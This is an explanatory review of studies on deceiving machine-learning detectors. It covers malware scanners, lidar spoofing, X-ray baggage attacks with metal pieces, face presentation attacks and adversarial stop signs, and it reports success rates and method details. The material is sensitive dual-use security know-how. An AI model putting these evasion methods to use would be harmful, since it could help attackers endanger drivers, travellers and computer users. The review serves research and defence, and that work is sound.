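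Against the commercial products, the attack took between 22 and 61 seconds on average to produce an altered file, and the success rate levelled off after about 30 attempts per file. Against EMBER, the success rate was still rising after 50. Changing one byte was enough for 74 files across the four commercial products, or about 6% of the successes, so the study's abstract overstates the result when it says that one byte was "often" enough.

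Song and colleagues disconnected the virtual machines from the network, so these rates cover only the scanner on the customer's computer, without help from the cloud. They concede that a connected product may leave a file in place while it uploads a copy to inspect more closely, which their test would have counted as an escape. A later section covers what products lose without a connection. Three of the six researchers worked at Avast, an antivirus vendor, and the study doesn't name the products. *MAB-Malware*, cited earlier, is a later version of the same research, so the two studies should count as one piece of evidence.

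Malware that escaped the scanner usually did not do its damage, because most of the commercial products detected the altered files by their behaviour when they ran. The exception was one product whose scanner and behavioural detection both missed altered ransomware, a program that holds files for ransom, and let it encrypt the user's files. The changes were not designed to disguise what the program did, so the product's behavioural detection would probably have missed the original ransomware too if the scanner had not caught it first.

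The next table compares these tests. The first three rows come from Lucas and colleagues and the last two from Song and colleagues.

| Target | Attacker's access | Malicious files | Tries per file | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three research models | White-box | 100 | 10 runs of up to 200 rounds | 99–100% with one of the strongest versions |
| The same three models | Model's score | 100 | 3 runs of up to 200 rounds | 59–95% |
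| 68 products on VirusTotal | Transfer only | 95 | No feedback from the products | Up to 85%, for one product |
| EMBER | Black-box | 1,000 | Still rising after 50 attempts | 56% |
| Four commercial products | Whether the file was removed | 1,000 | Levels off after about 30 attempts | 24–42% |

The last two rows offer the fairest comparison between a research model and commercial products, because both faced the same attack with the same starting files. The commercial products did better, probably because an altered file had to get past both signatures and learned models. The near-perfect rates in the first row come from a different attack with much more information, so comparing them with the commercial rates doesn't show how much better commercial products are.

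### A vendor's account of its own model

Kaspersky has published an attack on a neural network that its staff built to resemble the one in its products. They trained it on about 300 million files, half of them malicious, and set its detection threshold to allow one false alarm per 100,000 harmless files. At that threshold, the model alone detected about 60% of malware. The other components of Kaspersky's products are supposed to catch the rest.

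A white-box attack let about 89% of the malicious files that the model had caught escape detection. Changing only the features that record the text inside a file was enough for 80%, and changing only the statistics of added sections was enough for about 73%. If all malicious files were altered with the white-box attack, the share that the model catches would fall from 60% to about 7% (0.6 × 0.11).

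Kaspersky's staff also looked for a single addition that would make any malicious file look harmless. The best one removed 17% of detections, and choosing among several removed 25% to 30%. So the attack worked far better when they tailored it to each file.

The researchers then worked without access to the model, training substitutes on a new set of files labelled with the verdicts of the original model or the full product. Attacks developed on the substitutes worked against the original about as well as the white-box attack had, although they needed more steps. Hiding the model on a server would therefore have given little protection as long as attackers could still compute the features and obtain verdicts.

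The vendor chose and built the model itself, and nobody outside the company has checked its account. The result reflects badly on the model but helps the vendor, which goes on to recommend its own multi-layered products. The attack also changed the lists of numbers that describe files, not the files themselves, within limits meant to reflect what an attacker could really add. The 89% is therefore the success rate for plausible lists, and the rate for working malicious programs might be lower.

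### Espionage malware in 2026

From November 2024 to February 2026, the Austrian testing laboratory AV-Comparatives (2026) compared 14 consumer antivirus products on 7,579 malicious files from 126 publicly documented espionage groups. The products came from Microsoft, Kaspersky, Bitdefender and McAfee, among others (AMTSO, *AV-Comparatives*, 2026). Every product detected more than 99% of the unaltered files when the files ran.

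The testers also made minor changes to files. These changed each file's hash, a fingerprint computed from its exact bytes, but left its malicious behaviour as it was. Detection then fell for some products. AV-Comparatives' announcement doesn't say by how much, but readers of the full report quote some detection rates in *AV-Comparatives APT Detection Coverage Test 2026* (Minimalist, 2026), a discussion on the MalwareTips forum. Subtracting those rates from 100% gives the share of files that each product missed:

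| Product | Missed by scanning, unaltered files | Missed on execution, probably altered files |
|---|---|---|
| Quick Heal | 20.2% | 10.2% |
| Trend Micro | 16.1% | 6.7% |
| Dr. Web | 25.2% | 3.7% |
| Panda | 8.0% | 0.2% |

These figures are second-hand, and the person who posted them was unsure whether the last column referred to altered files. If the numbers are right, the column must refer to altered files for three of the products, because AV-Comparatives says every product detected more than 99% of the originals. Quick Heal would then have missed about 10% of the altered files when they ran, compared with less than 1% of the originals.

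The poster chose these four products because they did much better in execution than in scanning, so they are not typical of the 14. Another participant in the discussion names only Quick Heal, Sophos, Trend Micro and Dr. Web as clearly worse than the others on altered files. The participant also reports that the execution phase used only a few hundred files. With 300 files, a 10% miss rate would have a margin of error of about three percentage points.

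Forum members also object that the files were old and that vendors had had plenty of time to study them. That is a good reason not to read the 99% as a forecast for new malware. The objection applies less to the fall after minor changes, because the malware was just as familiar and only its exact bytes were new. The changes were crude and not optimised against a particular detector, so an adaptive attacker would presumably do better. According to passages from the report that forum members quote, the study was designed mainly to find out whether vendors deliberately overlook the tools of particular governments, and it found no sign that they do.

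The laboratory also runs a test closer to the system level. In AV-Comparatives' *Advanced Threat Protection Test 2025* (2025), testers carried out 15 targeted attacks by hand and counted a computer as compromised if the attack set up a stable connection to the attacker's server. A product could therefore pass by blocking the attack at any stage, with any of its components. The 2025 edition for business products also includes a false alarm test.

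Fifteen attacks are too few to establish a low failure rate. Even if they were a random sample of independent attacks, a product that stopped all 15 could still fail to stop up to about 18% of such attacks (at 95% confidence). Vendors of consumer products could also opt out before the test began, and AV-Comparatives says some are still improving their products before taking part. The products with published results may therefore be stronger than average.

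### Brittleness and updates

This evidence suggests that detection before a program runs depends heavily on superficial traits. Signatures and learned models are vulnerable to different changes. A one-byte change can break a signature, but it had little effect on EMBER, a learned model that summarises each file in 2,350 numbers, which one byte barely alters. EMBER was much more vulnerable to large additions of harmless-looking content. A product that combines the two methods is harder to get past, though an outsider can rarely tell which of them failed.

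Vendors can fairly reply that they update their products and that published attack success rates describe versions no longer in use. Lucas and colleagues used malware first seen in 2020 for their research models, and Song and colleagues ran their products on Windows 7. Neither study shows how well a product protects its customers today. Vendors also learn from the files they miss. Joyce and colleagues found that several products came to detect files that all of them had missed at first.

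But a vendor can learn to recognise particular altered files without fixing the weakness that let them through. Most of the altered files that got past Microsoft's Defender in *Mutate to Bypass* still did so a month later. AV-Comparatives gave vendors the files their products had missed, then scanned the unaltered files again. According to the forum discussion, the scanning figures in the table above come from that second round. If so, scanning by the four products still missed between 8% and 25% of the unaltered files. Some of these misses may be deliberate, since a vendor can choose to rely on behavioural detection for old malware.

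A vendor that blocks every file it receives may still be vulnerable to the next variant, which the attack by Song and colleagues took about a minute or less to produce. To find out whether an update has fixed the weakness, researchers would have to rerun the whole attack on the updated product, not just rescan old files. They would need to use the same number of attempts and compare the new success rate with the old one.

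## How often are lidar, X-ray scanners and face recognition deceived?

To deceive a sensor, an attacker has to produce a physical signal in the right place at the right moment, whereas a malware author can edit a file directly. In controlled tests, a roadside laser hid a pedestrian from a moving car's lidar detector at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away, and small pieces of metal in a bag cut an X-ray detector's accuracy score from 91 to 33 out of 100. The best software for spotting fake faces missed no fakes of some types but 62% of another type. These figures measure different things, so they can't show which sensor is weakest, and none comes from a complete system in everyday use.

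### How lidar works and where a laser interferes

Lidar fires short laser pulses in many directions and times their reflections. If a reflection returns after a time Δt, the distance to the object is

d = c × Δt / 2

where c is the speed of light and the division by two accounts for the trip there and back. A reflection that takes 200 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) comes from 30 metres away. Each measurement becomes a point in space, and the points together form a point cloud. A detector searches the cloud for shapes such as cars and people, and the driving software decides whether to brake.

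By aiming a laser at the lidar, an attacker can make a reflection seem to arrive earlier or later, which moves the measured point nearer or farther along the same line of sight. An injection attack creates false points that form a nonexistent object, and the car may brake for it. A removal attack scatters a real object's points or moves them out of range, and the car may hit the object.

This research dates from 2015, and for years nearly all of it used one older model, the Velodyne VLP-16. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, widened it to nine commercial lidars. Their main results cover seven:

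| Lidar | Feature that hinders attacks | Points injected | Points removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velodyne VLP-16 (older) | None | 6,523 | 5,358 |
| Velodyne VLP-32c (older) | Fires two pulses at once | 9,711 | 8,778 |
| Livox Horizon | Timing randomisation | 19,182 | about 19,200 |
| RoboSense Helios | Timing randomisation | 3,203 | 4,108 |
| RealSense L515 | Timing randomisation | 321 | about 206,000 |
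| Ouster OS1-32 | Timing randomisation | 28 | 28 |
| Hesai XT32 | Pulse coding | 113 | 113 |

A nearby car takes up roughly 2,000 points, so several of these totals would be enough for a ghost car if the attacker could arrange the points. Only the VLP-16 allowed that. The researchers followed its regular scan to draw cars, people and text, with errors of about 10 centimetres within a frame. On the VLP-32c, false points always came in pairs at the same distance. The team had no suitable laser for the OS1-32's rare wavelength, so that sensor's low figures are weak evidence about its design.

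Timing randomisation varies the interval between pulses, so the attacker can't predict the next one. On the Horizon this misplaces false points by up to 45 metres. Pulse coding, which Sato and colleagues call fingerprinting, sends pulses in pairs with a varying gap, and the lidar ignores reflections whose gap doesn't match. Manufacturers introduced both features to stop lidars from interfering with one another, so any protection against attackers is a by-product.

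### How far randomisation and coding helped

Sato and colleagues tested whether detectors would report a ghost car by adding the errors they had measured to simulated scenes, with the ghost up to 14 metres ahead. Without randomisation, the attack succeeded 80% to 100% of the time, depending on the detector. With the randomisation used in five commercial lidars, the average success rate fell to between 16% and 34%. Pulse coding at the XT32's level lowered the success rate by only 3% on average, because about a hundred correctly placed points can be enough for a detector to report a car.

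The detector's training data mattered at least as much as the lidar. A network trained on the public nuScenes dataset reported the ghost every time, at every level of randomisation. The same network trained on data from Apollo, Baidu's driving software, reported it 10% of the time on average. The nuScenes version would report a car from as few as ten points, so it was easy to deceive with a ghost car but hard to make it miss a real one. This is another form of the trade-off between false alarms and misses.

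Removal attacks don't need precise timing, because the attacker floods the lidar with pulses and random false returns drown out the real ones. In an outdoor test, the attack hid five parked cars from Apollo's detector in every frame for more than ten seconds. In simulation, timing randomisation lowered the success rate by 35% on average compared with the VLP-16, and pulse coding lowered it by 63%.

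The team then ran the attack in a driving simulator, where a car under Apollo's control approached a stationary car at 40 km/h. When the attack began at least 18 metres away, the car crashed in all ten runs with each of three lidars (VLP-16, VLP-32c and Helios). When it began at 10 metres, only one run in 30 ended in a crash. With the XT32, the car never crashed in 70 runs, although the attack had succeeded up to 32% of the time against a detector alone. The researchers think too few points disappeared to deceive the tracker, the software that links detections across frames.

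So in 2023 pulse coding looked like a strong defence against removal, but nobody had yet designed an attack against it.

### Lidar attacks at driving speed

Before February 2025, nobody had attacked a lidar moving faster than about 5 km/h, or from more than 15 metres away. That month Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, presented a roadside device that finds a lidar, follows it and keeps a laser on it from up to 110 metres. They also designed a removal attack that exploits partial knowledge of when the lidar scans to get past pulse coding. In a stationary test it removed 96% of the XT32's points in the target area, compared with at most about 20% for the older attack, and hid a real car 98% of the time for 15 seconds. So although attacks on the XT32 had failed in the simulator, an adaptive attack succeeded.

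In the tests at speed, a person drove a car with a lidar on its roof along a private road towards a pedestrian standing beside the lane. The team made four runs at each of six speeds, and the attack was not noticeably less effective at higher speeds. The next table gives the results at 60 km/h, with the baseline miss rate calculated from the study's runs without a laser. The team used the older removal attack on the Horizon and the new one on the Hesai AT128, which has pulse coding.

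| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon: baseline miss rate | Horizon: attack success rate | AT128: baseline miss rate | AT128: attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
| 0–10 m | 50% | 85% | 68% | 27% |

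The Horizon results are convincing at the distances that matter most for braking. Between 20 and 40 metres, its detector always found the pedestrian without the laser and almost never with it. Braking from 60 km/h takes about 20 metres once the brakes are on.

The AT128 results are convincing only at longer range. At 20 to 30 metres, the detector missed the pedestrian half the time with or without an attack. At the closest range, it missed less often under attack than without one, so something other than the laser must have caused many of the misses there. The samples are also small. At 60 km/h a car covers ten metres in 0.6 seconds, so if the lidar records ten frames a second, four runs give about 24 frames for each row.

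The same study includes the only tests in which driving software controlled a real vehicle under attack. The vehicle was a small development platform with a VLP-32c lidar and Autoware, an open-source driving system. At 5 km/h, it stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable car without an attack but hit the car under a removal attack. At 15 km/h, it stopped for a ghost wall and stayed there until the attack ended. These runs show that the effects are possible but don't measure how often they would occur. The vehicle found objects by grouping nearby points, without a learned model, so the weakness lies in the lidar measurement and a better-trained detector would not remove it.

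Sato and colleagues expect that a car could detect such an attack because the random points have a distinctive pattern, and *From Lab to Road* (Suzuki, Sato and colleagues, 2025) returns to detection. Detecting an attack doesn't restore the lidar's view, however. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) describes the attacked point cloud as close to random noise, from which the scene can't be recovered. It proposes working instead from the full waveform, the complete record of the returning light before the lidar reduces it to points.

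Newer attacks go beyond object detection. *PhantomLiDAR* (2025) disturbs the lidar's electronics with electromagnetic interference, so defences that check only the light may not help. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) targets the software that works out a vehicle's position from lidar, and claims the first real-world attack of this type on a robot over a long route. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) extends the attack to cities and building interiors, where the many landmarks had often defeated earlier versions. It also proposes a defence that compares the position calculated from lidar with an estimate from motion sensors, which a laser can't reach.

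### Metal pieces in the baggage scanner

An X-ray scanner sends a beam through a bag and measures how much comes out. If a beam of intensity I₀ passes through a thickness x of material, the remaining intensity is

I = I₀ × exp(−μx)

where μ depends on the material's density and atomic composition. Software converts the result into an image in which metal usually looks blue and organic material orange. A detector then draws boxes around items such as knives, and a human inspector looks at the image.

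Printed patterns that deceive cameras don't work on X-ray scanners, because ink barely affects the beam. *X-Adv* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) instead optimised the shape and position of small metal pieces placed near a prohibited item, without covering it, so that they add misleading shapes to the image. An attacker could also hide a knife inside an iron box, but inspectors would find that suspicious.

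The team printed 16 iron pieces, packed them with ordinary belongings and blades, and took 80 images with a commercial scanner of a model common in stations and airports. They tested the images on three detectors: DOAM and LIM, which were designed for X-ray images, and Faster R-CNN, a general-purpose network. They had developed the pieces on another copy of DOAM, so all three tests were transfer attacks. The table gives the scores for DOAM and Faster R-CNN as mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of items the detector finds with the share of its reports that are correct.

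| Metal pieces | DOAM | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.4 | 95.4 |
| In the optimised position | 33.2 | 24.7 |
| Shifted and rotated slightly | 51.0 | 57.4 |
| In a random position | 76.2 | 75.6 |

The third row is probably closer to practice than the second, since belongings shift when a bag goes onto the belt. Adding pieces also strengthened the attack. In a separate set of 210 packed boxes, one piece cut DOAM's score from 92 to 73, and four cut it to 28.

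The score falls when a detector misses a blade, but also when it reports a folding knife as scissors or draws extra boxes where there is nothing, and either of those mistakes might still lead an inspector to open the bag. A fall from 91 to 33 therefore does not mean that the detector missed 58% of the blades. In a digital test, Liu and colleagues compared their usual attack, which causes any wrong label, with a version designed to make items vanish into the background. The usual attack lowered the score further, to 23 compared with 39, but the vanishing version caused more missed items, 1,632 compared with 1,274, so it would be more useful to a smuggler.

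The researchers used a commercial scanner but had to train their own detectors, because the manufacturer keeps its detection software secret. The study's introduction therefore overstates the result by describing it as a successful attack on a commercial inspection system. The results date from 2023 and may not apply to newer software.

An inspector would still see the blade in the image, uncovered, next to some oddly shaped bits of metal. Liu and colleagues therefore expect that a real attacker would struggle to get past a staffed checkpoint, and they advised an airport to pay attention to its use of human inspectors. This is plausible, but they didn't test it with inspectors. It also depends on how the checkpoint works, because inspectors who look only at bags the detector has flagged would not see a blade it missed.

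### Masks, photographs and screens

A face recognition system takes a picture of a face, uses a network to turn it into a list of numbers, and accepts the person if the list is close enough to a stored one. A photograph of the right person can also produce a close match, so many systems add a second detector that checks whether the camera is pointed at a real, undisguised face.

Holding a photograph, a screen or a mask up to the camera is a presentation attack. The attacker may want to impersonate someone, for example to get into their bank account, or to avoid recognition (evasion), for example at the door of a casino. An attacker can also bypass the camera and feed a video straight into the software, which is not a presentation attack.

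The international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 defines two error rates for the second detector. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of fakes that it accepts as genuine, and testers calculate it separately for each type of fake:

APCER for type i = accepted fakes of type i / all fakes of type i

The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the detector's false alarm rate, the share of genuine faces it rejects. As with malware detectors, the false alarm rate and the share of attacks missed each mean little without the other.

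Each type of fake needs its own success rate because an average can hide a serious weakness. Suppose testers try ten types of fake 100 times each. Nine types succeed once each and the tenth succeeds 95 times. The average success rate is 10.4% (104 in 1,000), but an attacker who learns about the tenth type will succeed 95% of the time. If the tenth type is expensive, so the testers try it only 20 times and succeed 19 times, the average drops to 3% (28 in 920) even though the detector is no better.

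The average is the right figure if attackers choose their fakes in the same proportions as the testers. The worst case is the right figure if attackers know which fake works and can afford it. Real attackers are probably somewhere in between, though they can learn from one another which fakes work.

### NIST's evaluation

*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) reports the first such evaluation by the US standards institute, NIST. NIST tested 82 prototype algorithms from 45 developers on about 20,000 images of fakes and 21,000 of genuine faces. The table shows the share of fakes that the best algorithm missed when it rejected 1% of genuine faces. NIST named only the types of fake that several developers' algorithms detected well.

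| Type of fake | Missed, impersonation | Missed, evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Photo or screen, edges and hands visible | 0% | 0.9% |
| Photo or screen, zoomed in | 0.5% | 6% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 0% | 5% |
| Protective face mask | Not tested | 0% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 7% | 13% |
| Undisclosed type 2 | Not tested | 12% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 13% | 62% |
| Undisclosed type 5 | Not tested | 0% |
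| Undisclosed type 7 | 1.2% | 14% |
| Undisclosed type 9 | Not tested | 5.2% |

The ten real rates in the evasion column show the same pattern as the invented example: they average about 12%, but the worst is 62%. Pooling all the images would give an even lower rate of about 10%, because only 3% of them were type 4.

Even this table overstates the performance a customer would get from a single product, because each entry comes from whichever algorithm did best on that type. When Ngan and colleagues added up the scores of four of the more accurate algorithms, the combination beat the best single algorithm on every type of impersonation and most types of evasion. Many algorithms also did better with video than with a single picture.

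A stricter threshold can reduce the misses, but it also rejects more genuine faces. To miss only 1% of type 4 fakes in the evasion test, the best algorithm had to reject 19% of genuine faces. That rate may be acceptable for opening a bank account, where staff can check the rejected applicants, but it is hardly acceptable at a busy border gate.

The zeros are also uncertain. The test included only 207 images of silicone masks, so a system that caught them all could still have a true miss rate of up to about 1.4%, or more if many of the images show the same mask or wearer.

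*Biometric presentation attack detection shows maturity in NIST evaluation*, an article in the trade publication Biometric Update, concludes that businesses using the best software can be confident of catching most fakes. That is fair on average across these types, but it offers little reassurance against an attacker who can choose type 4. The institute took all its attacks from public sources, so attackers can find them too.

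In other respects the evaluation may make products look weaker than they are. It covered only software that analyzes pictures after they are taken. Many phones also measure depth or use infrared light, and some apps ask the user to blink or turn their head. An impersonator also has to get past the face matching, so a mask the second detector accepts may still fail because it doesn't resemble the victim enough.

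### Laboratory, outdoor and operational tests

The evidence for the three sensors comes from different points on the way from laboratory to everyday use:

| Sensor | Laboratory evidence | Most realistic test described here | What that test left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar | Nine commercial units, plus simulations | Private road, up to 60 km/h with a human driver and 15 km/h under software control | A commercial driverless car, with all its sensors, at normal speed |
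| Baggage X-ray | Four detectors on stored images | 80 bags and boxes through a commercial scanner | The scanner's own detection software, and inspectors at work |
| Face recognition | 82 algorithms on stored images | None beyond the laboratory | Live attackers, and complete products with their own cameras |

Lidar has the most realistic tests, but the results at 60 km/h and the crash at 5 km/h come from different vehicles, lidars and detectors. None of these studies showed a laser causing a car to crash at 60 km/h. Sato and colleagues argue that such a crash is very likely to be feasible, but concede that companies such as Waymo may have their own defences. They warned several companies before publishing.

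For X-ray, the missing test would be fairly cheap to run. An airport or a manufacturer could send such bags through a working checkpoint unannounced and count how many get through with the blade still inside. That count would measure how often the whole checkpoint fails, which mean average precision can't.

NIST's evaluation is far larger than the other tests, is independent of the developers, and ran every algorithm on the same images. But it used stored images, whereas a live attacker can tilt the mask, dim the lights or try again after a rejection. A low miss rate per image therefore doesn't guarantee a low miss rate per attacker.

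## Does deceiving one component defeat the whole system?

Deceiving one component often does not defeat the whole system. In one simulated driving test, a printed pattern with a 71% success rate against a stop-sign detector never made the car run the stop sign, because the rest of the driving system still registered the sign in time to brake. When the same researchers redesigned their patterns for the distances at which the car has to decide whether to stop, it ran the sign in about 70% of trials, even though the success rates against the detectors rose by only about 20 percentage points.

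Few studies measure an attack's effect on both the component and the whole system. *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 53 papers on attacks and defences for driving AI. Only about a quarter of the works tested the effect on the vehicle's driving, and for attacks on camera detectors, the most popular target, the share was 7%. One reason is that a real driverless test vehicle costs about $250,000. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2024) started from 9,748 search results and ended with 21 papers that follow an attack on a learned model through to a failure of the vehicle.

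### Stop signs in a simulated car

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, used three published methods for hiding stop signs (RP2, SIB and FTE) in five attacks on four detectors. Each attack is a pattern printed on the face of the sign and designed with full knowledge of the detector. The team printed full-size signs, stood them at the roadside and filmed them along the path a car would take, from 45 metres away to 4 metres. They then calculated each attack's success rate in nine distance bands.

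The researchers then put these rates into a driving simulator. Whenever the sign was in view, the simulator deleted the detection with the probability measured at that distance. A tracker, a planner and a controller determined whether the car braked, and the car's movement determined the next view. A run counted as a violation if the car crossed the stop line. The researchers ran each attack ten times at 25, 30 and 35 mph, the usual speeds on American roads with stop signs.

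The attacks' success rates against the detectors, averaged over the nine bands, were 71%, 53%, 53%, 41% and 5%. None of the attacks caused a violation at speeds where the car reliably stopped for an unaltered sign.

The 71% figure overstates the attack's effect even at the component level. The detector in that test, the older YOLO v2, never found an unaltered sign more than 20 metres away, and the success rate includes misses beyond that distance. Averaged the same way, its miss rate for unaltered signs was about 66%, so the pattern added only about five percentage points. Between 10 and 20 metres, the detector found the altered sign slightly more often than the unaltered one.

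The SIB attack on a newer detector, YOLO v3, cut the detection rate from 80% to 38% between 20 and 25 metres. But at 30 mph the car needed only about 15 metres to stop, and between 15 and 20 metres the detector still found the sign in 90% of frames. The tracker was therefore following the sign while the car still had room to stop.

### Why the patterns worked at the wrong distances

Wang and colleagues traced the failures to two design faults. One concerns the size of the sign in the image. An attacker optimises a pattern over many simulated views, and earlier attacks gave every apparent size equal weight. A real approach does not. If a sign of width L is at distance D from a camera with focal length f, its size in the image is

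s = fL / D

If the car starts at distance D₀ and drives at a steady speed v while the camera takes η frames per second, the number of frames it has taken by the time the sign reaches size s is

F = (D₀ − fL/s) × η/v

Differentiating with respect to s gives

dF/ds = ηfL / (vs²)

The frequency of each size s is therefore proportional to 1/s². For example, the camera records about four times as many frames with the sign around 50 pixels wide as with it around 100. Weighting all sizes equally puts too much of the optimisation into large, nearby signs.

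The other fault is that earlier attacks did not consider the distances at which hiding a sign affects the car's driving. Hiding a sign within the braking distance has no effect, because by then the car is either already braking or unable to stop in time. Beyond the detector's range, the sign does not need hiding. Only the distances in between matter, and optimising a pattern for a wider range weakens it. In a purely simulated test at 15 to 20 metres, a pattern optimised for signs 30 to 100 pixels wide succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 1% for a pattern optimised for signs 30 to 416 pixels wide.

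The redesigned attacks weight the sizes correctly and concentrate on the critical distances. The table compares them with the original attacks, none of which caused a violation in these tests.

| Attack and detector | Success rate over all distances, before and after | Success rate at critical distances, before and after | Runs with a violation after the redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 on YOLO v2 | 71%, 88% | 33%, 85% | 100% at 25 mph |
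| FTE on YOLO v3 | 53%, 70% | 34%, 66% | 40% at 25 mph, 100% at 30 mph |
| FTE on YOLO v5 | 41%, 62% | 27%, 57% | 10% at 25 mph, 80% at 30 mph, 100% at 35 mph |

Correcting only the sizes raised the average violation rate to 20%, correcting only the range of distances raised it to 28%, and correcting both raised it to about 70%. The redesigned attack on YOLO v5 had a lower overall success rate against its detector than the original RP2 attack (62% compared with 71%), but it made the car run the sign in most runs at 30 and 35 mph. Ranking the two attacks by their component-level rates would therefore have rated the original, which was harmless, as more dangerous.

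The zero-violation result also depends on how hard the car brakes. The researchers repeated the original attack on YOLO v5 at 35 mph with other settings. When the car braked at 6 metres per second squared, there were still no violations. When it braked at 3.4, it ran the sign in 20% of runs with the tracker settings from Baidu's Apollo software and in 50% with those from Autoware. Stopping distance is v²/2a, where a is the deceleration, so the car needs 36 metres to stop with the gentler braking, compared with 20 with the harder braking. At 36 metres, the original pattern hid the sign in practically every frame.

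The result also does not carry over to other objects. An existing T-shirt pattern designed to hide its wearer from a detector led to collisions with the pedestrian in 47% of simulated runs, and a redesigned version raised that to 82%.

The simulation may understate the effect of the original attacks because it deleted detections independently from frame to frame. Real misses tend to come in runs, and a long run is what makes a tracker drop a sign. But the simulation also assumed that attackers had full knowledge of the detector, which they would seldom have for a commercial car, so it may overstate the threat in practice.

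### Tests on commercial cars

Ningfei Wang, who led the stop-sign study, also led tests of traffic-sign recognition in commercially available cars, reported in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024). Traffic-sign recognition reads signs through a windscreen camera and displays them to the driver. The team borrowed or rented four cars. They name five models from Tesla, Toyota, Nissan, Mazda and Hyundai, but not which four they tested or how each performed. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits and one recognised both, giving five functions to attack.

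The team knew nothing about the cars' detectors, so it built RP2, SIB and FTE patterns on two public detectors and relied on them also working against the cars. The three methods, two detectors and five functions gave 30 combinations. The team drove past each altered sign three times, at 5 mph on the roof of a car park. An attack counted as a success if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

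Two combinations succeeded in all three drives, and the other 28 failed in all three, so the overall success rate was 6.67%. Both successes were against the stop-sign function of the car that also read speed limits, and no attack succeeded against that car's speed-limit function.

| Method | Published rate of transfer between research models | Combinations that succeeded on commercial cars |
|---|---|---|
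| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

The published success rates did not predict the result. FTE had the highest published rate and had deceived an unnamed commercial car in its inventors' test, but it failed against all four cars tested here.

Three drives per combination are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. At 95% confidence, three failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate as high as 63%, and three successes with one as low as 37%. Wang and colleagues reply that each drive gives the car many chances to detect the sign, and that thirty drives per combination would have taken so long that the lighting would have changed. They also estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the cars with this function sold in the US in 2023. That estimate seems high, because it counts every car the five brands sold, while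 the team tested only one model from each of four brands.

These tests cover more of the system than tests of an isolated detector do, but they only measure what the dashboard displays. They don't test whether the driver would also have overlooked the real sign.

### An earlier test on a real car

Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) reported a much higher figure for a single car in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*. They printed altered speed-limit signs and drove an unnamed production car past them at 30 to 70 km/h on a test track in the Negev desert. About 40% of the signs deceived the car, and those that worked did so on almost every lap.

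The team generated about 1,500 candidate signs, showed them on a television screen to a camera at various angles and distances, and ran the pictures through a detector other than the one used to design the signs. About 100 candidates deceived that detector in more than 90% of views, and the researchers chose a smaller set of these by eye to print. The 40% is therefore the success rate of the most promising signs, not of the method as a whole. It is still a fair measure of the threat from a patient attacker, who needs only one sign that works.

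The two studies also define success differently. Morgulis and colleagues wanted the car to read a different speed limit. They counted an attack as successful if the car reported the speed they had chosen or if its sign recognition froze for about a minute. If the car ignored the sign, they counted a failure, because they considered ignoring a tampered sign a reasonable response. In the tests on four cars, the attackers wanted the car to miss the sign. So the fall from 40% to 6.67% does not show that cars became more secure between the two studies.

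### Signs that stay in memory

Wang and colleagues suspected that some form of memory in the cars made signs hard to hide. To test this, they parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, took the sign away, waited 20 to 60 seconds and then drove past the empty spot. Three of the four cars responded every time as if the sign were still there. A tracker typically keeps an undetected object for three seconds at most, but these cars stored the sign and its location until they had passed the spot, which the researchers call spatial memorisation.

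If a car remembers the signs it detects, hiding a real sign becomes harder and planting a false one becomes easier. Suppose the car captures 20 frames as it approaches, an attack's results are independent from frame to frame, and the car remembers a sign after detecting it once. An attack that hides a real sign in 90% of frames has about a 12% chance (0.9^20) of hiding it in all 20. An attack that makes a false sign appear in only 10% of frames has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9^20) of succeeding at least once.

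A real car may need more than one frame to store a sign, so Wang and colleagues divide the approach into periods. Let d be the distance at which the detector first finds an unaltered sign, v the car's speed and t the shortest time in which the car can store a sign. The approach then contains d/(vt) chances to store it. If researchers have measured the attack success rate in n equal distance bands, the estimated system-level rates are

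SysHA = ∏ (f_HA,i)^(d/(nvt))

SysAA = 1 − ∏ (1 − f_AA,i)^(d/(nvt))

Here ∏ is the product over bands i = 1 to n, f_HA,i is a hiding attack's success rate in band i, and f_AA,i is the success rate in that band of an attack that makes a false sign appear. With five bands and a 50% rate in each, the estimates are 3% for hiding, which has to succeed in every band, and 97% for a false sign, which has to appear in only one. The average rate over all frames is 50% for both attacks.

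The researchers used this formula to recalculate the three hiding methods' results on research models, averaging over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and storage times of up to one second.

| Method | Detector known: average rate | Detector known: SysHA | Transfer to six other detectors: average rate | Transfer to six other detectors: SysHA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 57% | 7% | 43% | 15% |
| SIB | 87% | 45% | 39% | 12% |
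| FTE | 48% | 5% | 36% | 11% |

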